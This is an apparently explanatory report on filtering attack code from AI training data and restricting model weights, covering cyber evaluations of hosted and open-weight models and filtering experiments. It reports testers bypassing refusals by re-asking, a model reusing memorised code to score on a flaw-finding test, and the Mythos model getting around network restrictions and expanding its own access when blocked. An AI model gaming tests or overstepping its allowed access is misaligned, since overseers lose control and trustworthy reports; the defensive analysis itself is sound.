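# Removing attack code from AI training data and restricting the copying of model weights to limit cyber misuse

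## The two measures and the misuse they are meant to limit

Data filtering and weight restriction are two proposed ways of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) models from helping people break into computer systems. A developer who filters data removes attack code before a model learns from it. Attack code here means exploits (programs or steps for taking advantage of a software flaw), the source code of malicious software, and working instructions for intrusion. It does not include ordinary code or descriptions of bugs. A developer or government that restricts weights limits who can obtain the numbers a model learned in training, and sometimes also the training code and settings used to produce them.

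The models discussed here are large language models, which write text and code and can also run commands on a computer, using each result to choose the next command. Much of their security skill is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (exploitable flaws) in critical software. The same model could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

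### How a model gets its abilities, and what its files let people do

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes a huge collection of text and code, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If the actual next fragment had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Weights that predict the next line of a published exploit well have to capture something of how the exploit works, so the choice of documents matters.

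Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. A coding model might try to fix thousands of broken programs, with an automatic test grading each attempt. This practice can teach the model a skill that no document in the pretraining data explicitly describes, so filtering those documents may not prevent the model from learning it.

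Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model unmonitored on their own machines and fine-tune it for a new purpose. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes considerably fewer resources than training the model did. Training code is the set of programs that prepare the data and run the training, and it contains nothing the model learned. A well-funded group could use it to train a similar model if it also had the data and the chips. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of layers in the network and the size of each adjustment to the weights. A rival who knows them can avoid many failed trial runs.

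An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. De Gregorio reserves "open-source" for releases that also include the training data and code, a standard most open-weight models do not meet. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor their use or cut it off. Hosting does not prevent distillation, a kind of copying in which someone trains one model on another's outputs, transferring ability without copying the weights.

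### Who might misuse a model, and at which step

An intrusion usually has several steps. The attacker studies the target, gets in (often through a deceptive message or an unpatched flaw), moves from the first machine to more valuable ones while avoiding detection, and then steals, encrypts or destroys data. How much a model helps at each step depends on who is using it. De Gregorio distinguishes between less-skilled individuals, criminal groups and state-sponsored teams.

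A novice lacks the skill for most of the steps in an attack. A model can write a convincing phishing message, explain why a ready-made attack tool has failed, or, if it is capable enough to work as an agent, carry out the steps itself. Skilled criminals already know the steps but are short of time and staff. A model lets them work at greater volume, so they can personalise more lures, rewrite malware faster to evade detection, and target more ransomware victims at once. A state has its own experts and can pay for its own models, so a model would help it by speeding up operations and searching for flaws that nobody else knows about.

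The two measures affect these groups unequally. A state could collect attack code and train it back into a filtered model, or steal weights that a developer had kept private. A novice could do neither alone, but if a model's weights are open, one skilled person can restore the removed ability and post the altered copy for anyone to use.

So far, defenders appear to face more attacks rather than new kinds of attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, which it attributes largely to freely available hacking frameworks running on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to hosted ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks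 were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Restricting the copying of weights would not stop attackers from using resold access to hosted models.

### Where each measure acts

Filtering the training data limits what the model knows. How well it works depends on the filter's recall (the share of unwanted material it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless material it wrongly removes). Suppose that one document in a thousand contains attack code, and that a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 of the 1,000 that contain attack code, along with 9,990 harmless ones. The model still learns from the 50 it missed. Because ordinary code is much more common than attack code, a filter with even a low false positive rate can remove a lot of good training material.

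Restricting weights limits who can run or change a model but doesn't alter what it knows. This report discusses it together with filtering because every other safeguard is lost or weakened once the weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Monitoring, user bans and classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers) all need control over access. A model's refusals remain after release, but anyone with the weights can often train them away easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

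AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* is the fullest official survey of the remaining safeguards. Some safeguards are built into the model itself, such as data filtering, fine-tuning designed to resist tampering, and marks in the weights that help investigators trace a copy. Developers can also release content filters and monitoring tools with the model. Anyone running the model can switch these off, but they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. A developer can also document the model, check who its customers are, release it in stages and watch each stage before going further, or decide not to publish the weights. Taking down a download page slows the model's spread but doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

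AISI's technical staff put data filtering and full-access audits near the top of this list. Data filtering lowers the risk of releasing a model, and full-access audits measure that risk. The auditors are given the weights and fine-tune the model towards harmful ends, to learn the worst it could do in someone else's hands. By contrast, a few dozen training examples can undo current forms of tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or other modification it takes to restore a removed capability.

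AISI states that these ratings are its staff's best guesses. The institute is also not a neutral judge of filtering, because it took part in an experiment in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times better than defences added after training. That experiment tested biological rather than cyber knowledge. The survey also lists as an open problem how the contents of training data relate to the harmful abilities that emerge from it.

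The rating is high because training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, and a little training in the other direction undoes the refusals. If filtering kept the knowledge out, a misuser has to find the material, train the model on it and check that the training worked. Filtering would keep some of its value even for a hosted model, because anyone who stole the weights would face the same work. Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of people who can attempt that work.

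### How testers measure the danger

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools, such as search engines and existing hacking software. Researchers can measure it directly by giving comparable groups of people the same task, one group with the model and one without. Marginal risk is the risk that publishing a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The choice of baseline strongly affects the result. If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing another adds little risk. Each release in a series can also look harmless compared with the one before, even as the capabilities available to everyone grow.

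Most published tests measure the model without a human user, so they are evidence of capability but only indirect evidence of uplift. The easiest to run are proxy benchmarks, which test less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous capability. One example is TACTL-183, a set of multiple-choice questions on offensive security from the research organisation MITRE. It doesn't test whether a model can carry out an attack. De Gregorio cites a score of over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, and concedes that multiple-choice tests have limitations.

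Capture-the-flag challenges come closer. The model must retrieve a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system, so scoring is automatic, but each challenge is small. AISI's "narrow cyber tasks" also test particular skills, such as web exploitation or cryptography. The institute grades them by the experience a person would need to complete them, from a technically trained person with little security knowledge to an expert with more than ten years in the field. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets, from triggering a crash to running code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome.

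Testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack requires a cyber range, a simulated network of machines with a chain of weaknesses. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on it in July 2026. The model reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on 20. The range has no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route through it. A success there shows that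 a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a foothold.

What a model remembers from its training data complicates these measurements. The testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, look for them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has already learned the original code can spot what has changed, even without internet access during the test, so a good score may partly reflect what was in the training data.

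### Cyber capability in late 2026

Progress has been fast by any of these measures. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

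The strongest hosted models can now break into a reasonably well-secured simulated network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy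 challenges, 39% of hard ones and none at the top level.

Open-weight models are some months behind hosted ones. The best one AISI has tested is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) places it level with Mythos 5, a hosted Anthropic model from June. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither got through Zero Energy. With ten attempts each, such small differences are weak evidence of which model is better. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

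In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to find and repair flaws before similar ability is available to everyone without the safeguards. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted models in 2027.

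## The argument for removing attack code, and why code may be harder than biology

The case for filtering attack code out of training data rests on four premises:

1. A model's ability to help with attacks comes from identifiable material in its training data.
2. Developers can find that material at an acceptable cost and error rate.
3. A model that never learned from the material cannot easily rebuild the ability, and neither can someone who obtains the model.
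4. Legitimate users lose little when the material goes.

For some parts of biology, all four are plausible. One question in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, asks which mutations researchers saw in an animal study of bird flu. The answer came from a laboratory experiment, so a model that has never read it can't work it out by reasoning. Few people outside virology would need a model to know it.

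Software is different from biology. A program is text, so anyone who reads it closely enough can find a flaw in it, and a computer can check in seconds whether an attack works.

### Knowledge, propensity and skill

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with and without dual-use biology text. Filtering appeared to work, and they had to explain why it had been less successful in earlier studies by Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, which removed toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models in those studies were sometimes less robust to certain manipulative prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. Both teams suspected that a model must have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better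 than the unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could bring the unwanted behaviour back.

In their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, they distinguish knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, in their sense, is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents can remove it. A propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise facts.

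Hacking falls partly on each side. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, defines the abilities it targets as those that require exposure to data from a particular domain. Some of an attacker's knowledge fits that definition, such as the details of a flaw in one version of one product, the commands of an attack tool, and the established ways around an operating system's protections. A model that had read nothing about these would have to rediscover them.

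Much of the rest is skill. *ExploitGym* (He, Holz and Song) describes exploitation as requiring low-level reasoning about programs (such as how they lay out memory), adaptation while the program runs, and sustained progress over a long task. A model could practise all of these by debugging ordinary software.

A bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows how general programming knowledge can help a model find vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The table stores the slice numbers in 16 bits and reserves 65,535 to mean "no owner". The counter that assigns the numbers has 32 bits and no upper limit, so in a frame with enough slices, a real slice can receive the reserved number,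 and the program then writes outside its memory. Anthropic thinks the bug would be hard to exploit. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it, yet explaining it takes only ordinary programming knowledge.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But it may have learned what to look for from thousands of older flaws, and filtering those out might have made it worse at finding new ones. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether having read about a flaw helps a model reproduce it. Its benchmark contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, and a model succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. The paper compares results on flaws disclosed before and after the end of each model's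 training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, and none of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference.

That result suggests that deleting records of individual bugs would not reduce this skill much. A model that has not read about one buffer overflow has still read about many others. The result is weak evidence, though, because the later groups contained only 88 to 142 flaws each, and GPT-4.1's fall from 9.7% to 5.6% would matter if it were real. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 also count against this conclusion, because remembered code contributed to most of the successes examined.

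### Whether a filter can find the material

Security writing as a whole is easy to find. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to collect security text for an open security assistant they were building. They ran it on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages containing about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It selected about 125 million documents with 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total. A developer could run a similar classifier, delete whatever it selected, and lose little of its training data.

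But that classifier separates security from other subjects. A filter for attack code has the harder task of separating attack from defence within security, and it must also recognise an unexplained exploit in an ordinary code repository. The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter was a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the pretraining collection, passed without further checks. Few people outside specialised biology use its vocabulary, but many terms used in attacks are common elsewhere in software. A "payload" is also the content of any network message, "injection" a standard way of connecting the parts of a program, and "overflow" a setting for laying out web pages. A word list for attack code would therefore send far more harmless material to the slower second stage, or miss more attack code.

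Many documents also mix harmful and useful material. A security advisory might contain a description of the flaw, advice on updating and a few lines of demonstration code. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens and keep the rest of the document. On medical text, this reduced the unwanted ability as much as deleting whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering the advisory this way might delete the demonstration code and keep the advice. It is uncertain whether the method would work as well on code, because most lines of an exploit look ordinary and the harm comes from how they combine.

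### One bug and the documents around it

CyberGym includes a patched bug in a program that reads MNG files, a format for animated images. The program could handle a certain block in the file only if the block contained at least five bytes. Given a shorter one, it read past the end of the memory it had set aside. This is a memory-safety bug, the most common kind of serious flaw in software written in C and C++. A bug like this leads people to write at least five kinds of document.

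| Document | What a model can learn from it | Could a filter drop it without harming defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Where the length check was missing, and what a correct one looks like | No. Fixes are ordinary code, and a model that repairs software has to learn from them |
| Advisory | Which versions have the bug, what kind it is and roughly where | Partly. Old advisories matter less, but defenders use them to decide what to update |
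| Secure-coding guide | The general rule: check a length before reading | No |
| Test case | A small file that used to crash the program, which the developers keep so they notice if the bug returns | Hardly. The same file may circulate elsewhere as a proof that the bug is real |
| Exploit | How to turn the error into something an attacker wants, such as stolen data or control of the program | Largely, for people who write software. Professional security testers would lose something |

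Wang and colleagues measured how much some of these documents help a model that receives them during the test. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the source code, and about 9% when also given a short text description (half of the descriptions were 24 words or fewer). The rate rose further when the researchers added a record of where the program had crashed, and then the patch. Patches are the documents defenders need most, but attackers have long used them to work out the flaws they repair and attack machines whose owners have not yet updated.

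The model solved the MNG case without any attack code. It searched the source code for names from the description, found a sample MNG file among the project's own tests, and altered the file until the program crashed. A filter that removed every exploit from the training data would have left all of that material in place.

The specialised material is about turning a crash into control of a machine, and this is also where the two sides of an older argument about secure coding come closest to agreeing. Critics of filtering object that a model with no security knowledge will write insecure code, that people will put this code online without review, and that criminals will take over the servers. A warning from the model wouldn't help much, because a user in a hurry will assume it doesn't apply to them.

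Proponents answer that a programmer needs only the defensive knowledge of common mistakes and how to avoid them. These mistakes are often ordinary bugs, and a filter should leave material about them in the training data, at least for models that write code. Most offensive knowledge is of no use for writing software. One example is how to defeat address space layout randomisation, a protection that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. The compiler and operating system apply it automatically, so a programmer can ignore it, but an attacker has to get past it. Knowing the specific flaws found in commercial products over the past few years doesn't help anyone write new code either, but it does help someone attack a machine that nobody has updated.

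The reply is convincing for exploit techniques but less so for records of past flaws, since a model presumably learns which mistakes are common, and how to spot them in someone else's code, by seeing many examples. A developer might make up some of the loss by teaching secure coding directly. In *PurpCode* (2025), a model first trains on a small set of worked examples that go through explicit safety and secure-coding rules, then learns to apply the rules more widely through reinforcement learning. But PurpCode starts with pretrained models, so it doesn't establish that the rules alone would be enough for a model whose pretraining had left security out.

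Results from medicine suggest that removing attack code might do the most damage to closely related skills. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, the penalty on correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27 compared with an unfiltered model. It rose by 0.44 for biology, the most closely related subject, and by only 0.03 for general knowledge. The skills closest to writing attack code are debugging, systems programming and defensive security, which are among the things developers most want a model to do well. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same underlying knowledge. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that developers should deliberately train models to hack.

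### Rebuilding the ability without the material

Even a perfect filter promises less than it seems to. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts this in mathematical terms. Let D_H be the harmful documents and Θ the model's weights. The mutual information I(D_H; Θ) measures how much someone could learn about one by examining the other. If the filter removes every harmful document, and the remaining documents are independent of them, then

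I(D_H; Θ) = 0.

When documents are removed from the training data, the model's weights contain no trace of them, but the model may still be good at the harmful task because harmless data can support the same task. For hacking, that data would include programming textbooks, processor manuals and millions of debugging sessions. The reasoning that lets a model use them for an attack also makes it useful for other tasks.

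Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is the most prominent evidence for this worry. Carlini and colleagues report that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws. They say the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. This does not show that a model can gain the ability without attack code, because a model can learn a great deal from exploits in its pretraining data even if its developer never intended it to.

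*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a commentary on the Mythos system card, argues that a model can also learn to hack through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The card records Mythos getting around network restrictions to download data that would shorten a task, and expanding its own access when something blocked it. If the model then completes the task, training may reinforce the workaround along with the solution. The commentary infers that Mythos learned to hack this way. The incidents are compatible with that, but they could equally result from a skill the model already had.

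Code suits this kind of learning far more than biology does. Programmers have tools called sanitizers that stop a program the moment it misuses memory, so a model looking for flaws gets quick and reliable feedback on every attempt. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported using an earlier model turned out to be real. A developer, or someone with a copy of the weights, could train a model without any written examples of attacks by having it practise on old software and rewarding each crash. Most questions in biology require laboratory work, which is slow and expensive.

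Millidge (2026) explains the skill differently in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*. According to a machine-written abstract of the essay, he credits targeted reinforcement learning and high-quality fine-tuning data more than general scaling, and expects open-source developers to copy the methods soon. He is inferring this from outside Anthropic, which knows what it trained on. If he is right, developers have more control over the ability than Anthropic's account implies, because they can choose not to run that training. But they would do this by leaving out practice tasks, which a pretraining filter wouldn't affect.

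An agent can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. Today's models run for hours with a browser and a command line, whereas in 2023, when the case for filtering was first made, its proponents could reasonably say that models able to research or reinvent a missing technique were still some way off. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. They suggest that a company hosting a model could give it access to a restricted reference library only when it is working for a trusted user. Nobody can enforce such a rule for an open-weight model, and much of the relevant material is on the public web.

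Public availability also weakens the argument that retraining would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be the main obstacle to restoring biological knowledge, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Suryanto and colleagues assembled 28,637 security documents from public sources and have released their datasets. Of these documents, 4,032 concern offensive skills, including write-ups of practice intrusions and collections of attack techniques. This material is concentrated in well-known places, which helps someone put it back about as much as it helps a developer remove it.

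Filtering can still be useful even if a model can rebuild the missing ability. If a novice downloads a model that has to rediscover each technique by trial and error, the attack takes longer, costs more and fails more often, which will be enough to stop some attackers. This argument is strongest when the missing ability is specialised and hard to rediscover, so a lot depends on how separate exploiting a flaw is from finding one.

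### Do coding and hacking scores move together?

If hacking and coding were the same skill, a model's score on one would predict its score on the other. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives strong coding ability as a reason to check a model for attack skills.

Wang and colleagues used CyberGym to test three models that other teams had tuned to repair bugs in software projects. All three did well on SWE-bench, the standard test of bug repair, but none reproduced more than 2% of CyberGym's flaws. Claude Sonnet 4, the best general model in the comparison, reproduced 17.9%. Practice at local repairs evidently did not carry over to tracing an input through a whole program. The tuned models had only 32 billion weights each, so their size may explain part of the gap. The result is also from 2025, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos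 Preview has come close to the highest score the benchmark allows.

Models' abilities to find flaws and to exploit them have also advanced at different times. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that its clear advance was in exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, is an extreme example. It found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but produced a working exploit from them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. So for a while at least, a model could be excellent at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, which is the combination that filtering is meant to produce.

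Later Claude models suggest that the combination may not last. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 after trying, during training, to hold back its cyber ability relative to its other abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes large gains in other areas, while *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's documentation, puts its cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6.

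The evidence from Opus 5, released in July, is harder to interpret. Anthropic states in the model's documentation that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and attributes its cyber skill to general progress. Quartz (2026) reports that on Anthropic's test using open-source projects, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but built working exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Taken alone, those figures suggest that exploitation needs something that general training doesn't supply.

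The Firefox results weaken that reading. According to figures quoted in *It was in the system card*, Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits, Opus 5 produced 131 and Mythos 5 produced 221, in 250 attempts each. Quartz reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from both Opus models, so such training does not explain the sixfold rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may reflect the missing training, or Mythos 5 may just be more capable overall.

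UK AISI has the same difficulty with its simulated networks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the record of the run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the general ability to keep a long plan going. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of filtering either, because they differ in size, data and training, and withholding cyber practice is a different intervention from removing attack code. Measuring that effect requires models trained identically except for the material removed.

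## Experiments that trained models with and without dangerous material

Several research teams have trained pairs of otherwise similar models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. These experiments tested the removal of biology, medicine and weapons knowledge, not hacking. Training a model twice in the same way never produces identical results, so a small difference in scores may be due to chance, while a large one suggests that the missing material is the cause.

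### Building a filter

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in more detail than anyone else has in public. They started with a definition of what to remove, borrowed from the makers of WMDP-Bio, who had sorted biology papers into 24,453 on dual-use topics and 66,360 on general biology.

The team next needed labelled examples to train a classifier. If the dual-use examples were all scientific papers, the classifier might simply learn to recognise scientific papers and miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam on the web. So the team had a language model rewrite the dual-use papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. A larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, labelled about 75,000 web pages. The classifier's finished training set held 198,184 documents. Its harmless examples included texts on offensive cybersecurity from a related test, WMDP-Cyber, so the filter learned to leave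 hacking material in.

Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute, so a less demanding keyword search runs first. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from the dual-use papers, and the team dropped those that were too common in general biology. That left 6,178 terms, a few of them as broad as "bioinformatics". Any document containing two or more terms counts as a hit. On labelled test documents, the search caught 98% of the unwanted ones (recall), but only 58% of its hits were unwanted (precision). Precision fell to 44% when the test set also included web pages.

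The team's strong filter deleted every hit. A gentler version passed the hits to the classifier, which scored each piece of a document from 0 to 1 and rejected the document if any piece scored above a threshold.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, so even weak signs of dangerous content were enough for removal, and the filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the last stage of training. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.02%. The keyword list alone removed 9.36%.

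Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the training data added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model. About half of that was used to generate synthetic examples. Filtering should add a smaller percentage for larger models, because the computing it needs depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also grows with the size of the model.

The last step was to retrain the models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then 50 billion from a richer mixture with many scientific papers. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the number of tokens the same for every model. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

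### What the filtered biology models could no longer answer

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first drops the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second, the completion version, never shows the model the options side by side. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

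The table gives the results for every combination of filters, along with scores on two tests of general ability. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
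| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

The strong filter, in the second row, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting model scored at the level of guessing on the completion version. On multiple choice it scored about ten points above guessing, and some of that margin may come from shortcuts that the screening missed.

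A filtered model could also do badly because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To test this, the team gave one filtered model and the unfiltered model extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

General ability held up well. MMLU fell by 1.7 points under the strong filter and by 0.1 under the gentler one in the third row. Even the larger fall may not be real, because differences of a point or two between single training runs don't mean much. LAMBADA scores ranged over seven points between these models, although the test involves finishing passages of ordinary prose, which has little to do with virology.

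O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go further by mixing false biology into the final stage of training. They had a model rewrite the dual-use papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and expected this to lower scores, but scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology writing, even when false, tuned the model to the subject and helped it guess.

Safety training applied after pretraining suppressed the biology answers about as well as filtering did. Filtering has an advantage only when someone tries to restore the knowledge.

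### How three points become a third

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of spotting dangerous documents, from matching a list of names to asking the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each one. The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some by answering harmful and harmless exam questions.

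Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines recall and precision into one number, with a maximum of 1). Sonnet would have cost too much to run over the whole pretraining collection, so the team used a far smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, that scored 0.94.

They then trained pairs of models of what they call medium size, drawing on a larger pool of text so that both twins trained on the same number of examples. On WMDP questions the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% relative reduction, which sounds like much more than 2.9 points. Both figures are correct. Guessing scores 25%, so only the part above 25% reflects knowledge:

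- Unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7
- Filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8
- Share kept: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's lead over random guessing was two-thirds as large as its unfiltered twin's. If each model guesses at random on the questions it can't answer, the twin's score of 33.7% means it can answer about 12 questions in every 100, and the filtered model's 30.8% means it can answer about 8.

The unfiltered model showed little knowledge to begin with, so a small change in its score is a large relative change, and the uncertainty is magnified in the same way. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

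By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 42% of the lead over guessing on multiple choice and all of it on the completion version. The two studies can be compared only roughly because their questions and models differed.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, natural science, prose or code at the threshold they chose. The code result is reassuring about side effects, but it has little bearing on a filter for attack code, because a filter aimed at weapons science is unlikely to delete much software.

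### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford chose to remove medical knowledge because small models can learn enough of it for its loss to be measurable. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens.

No large collection of text had every medical word marked, so the researchers made one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, which captured whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" as well as "catheter". They used these labels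 to train a small classifier that needs little compute. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program depends on the context.

The filter can apply either loss masking or removal to a marked token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

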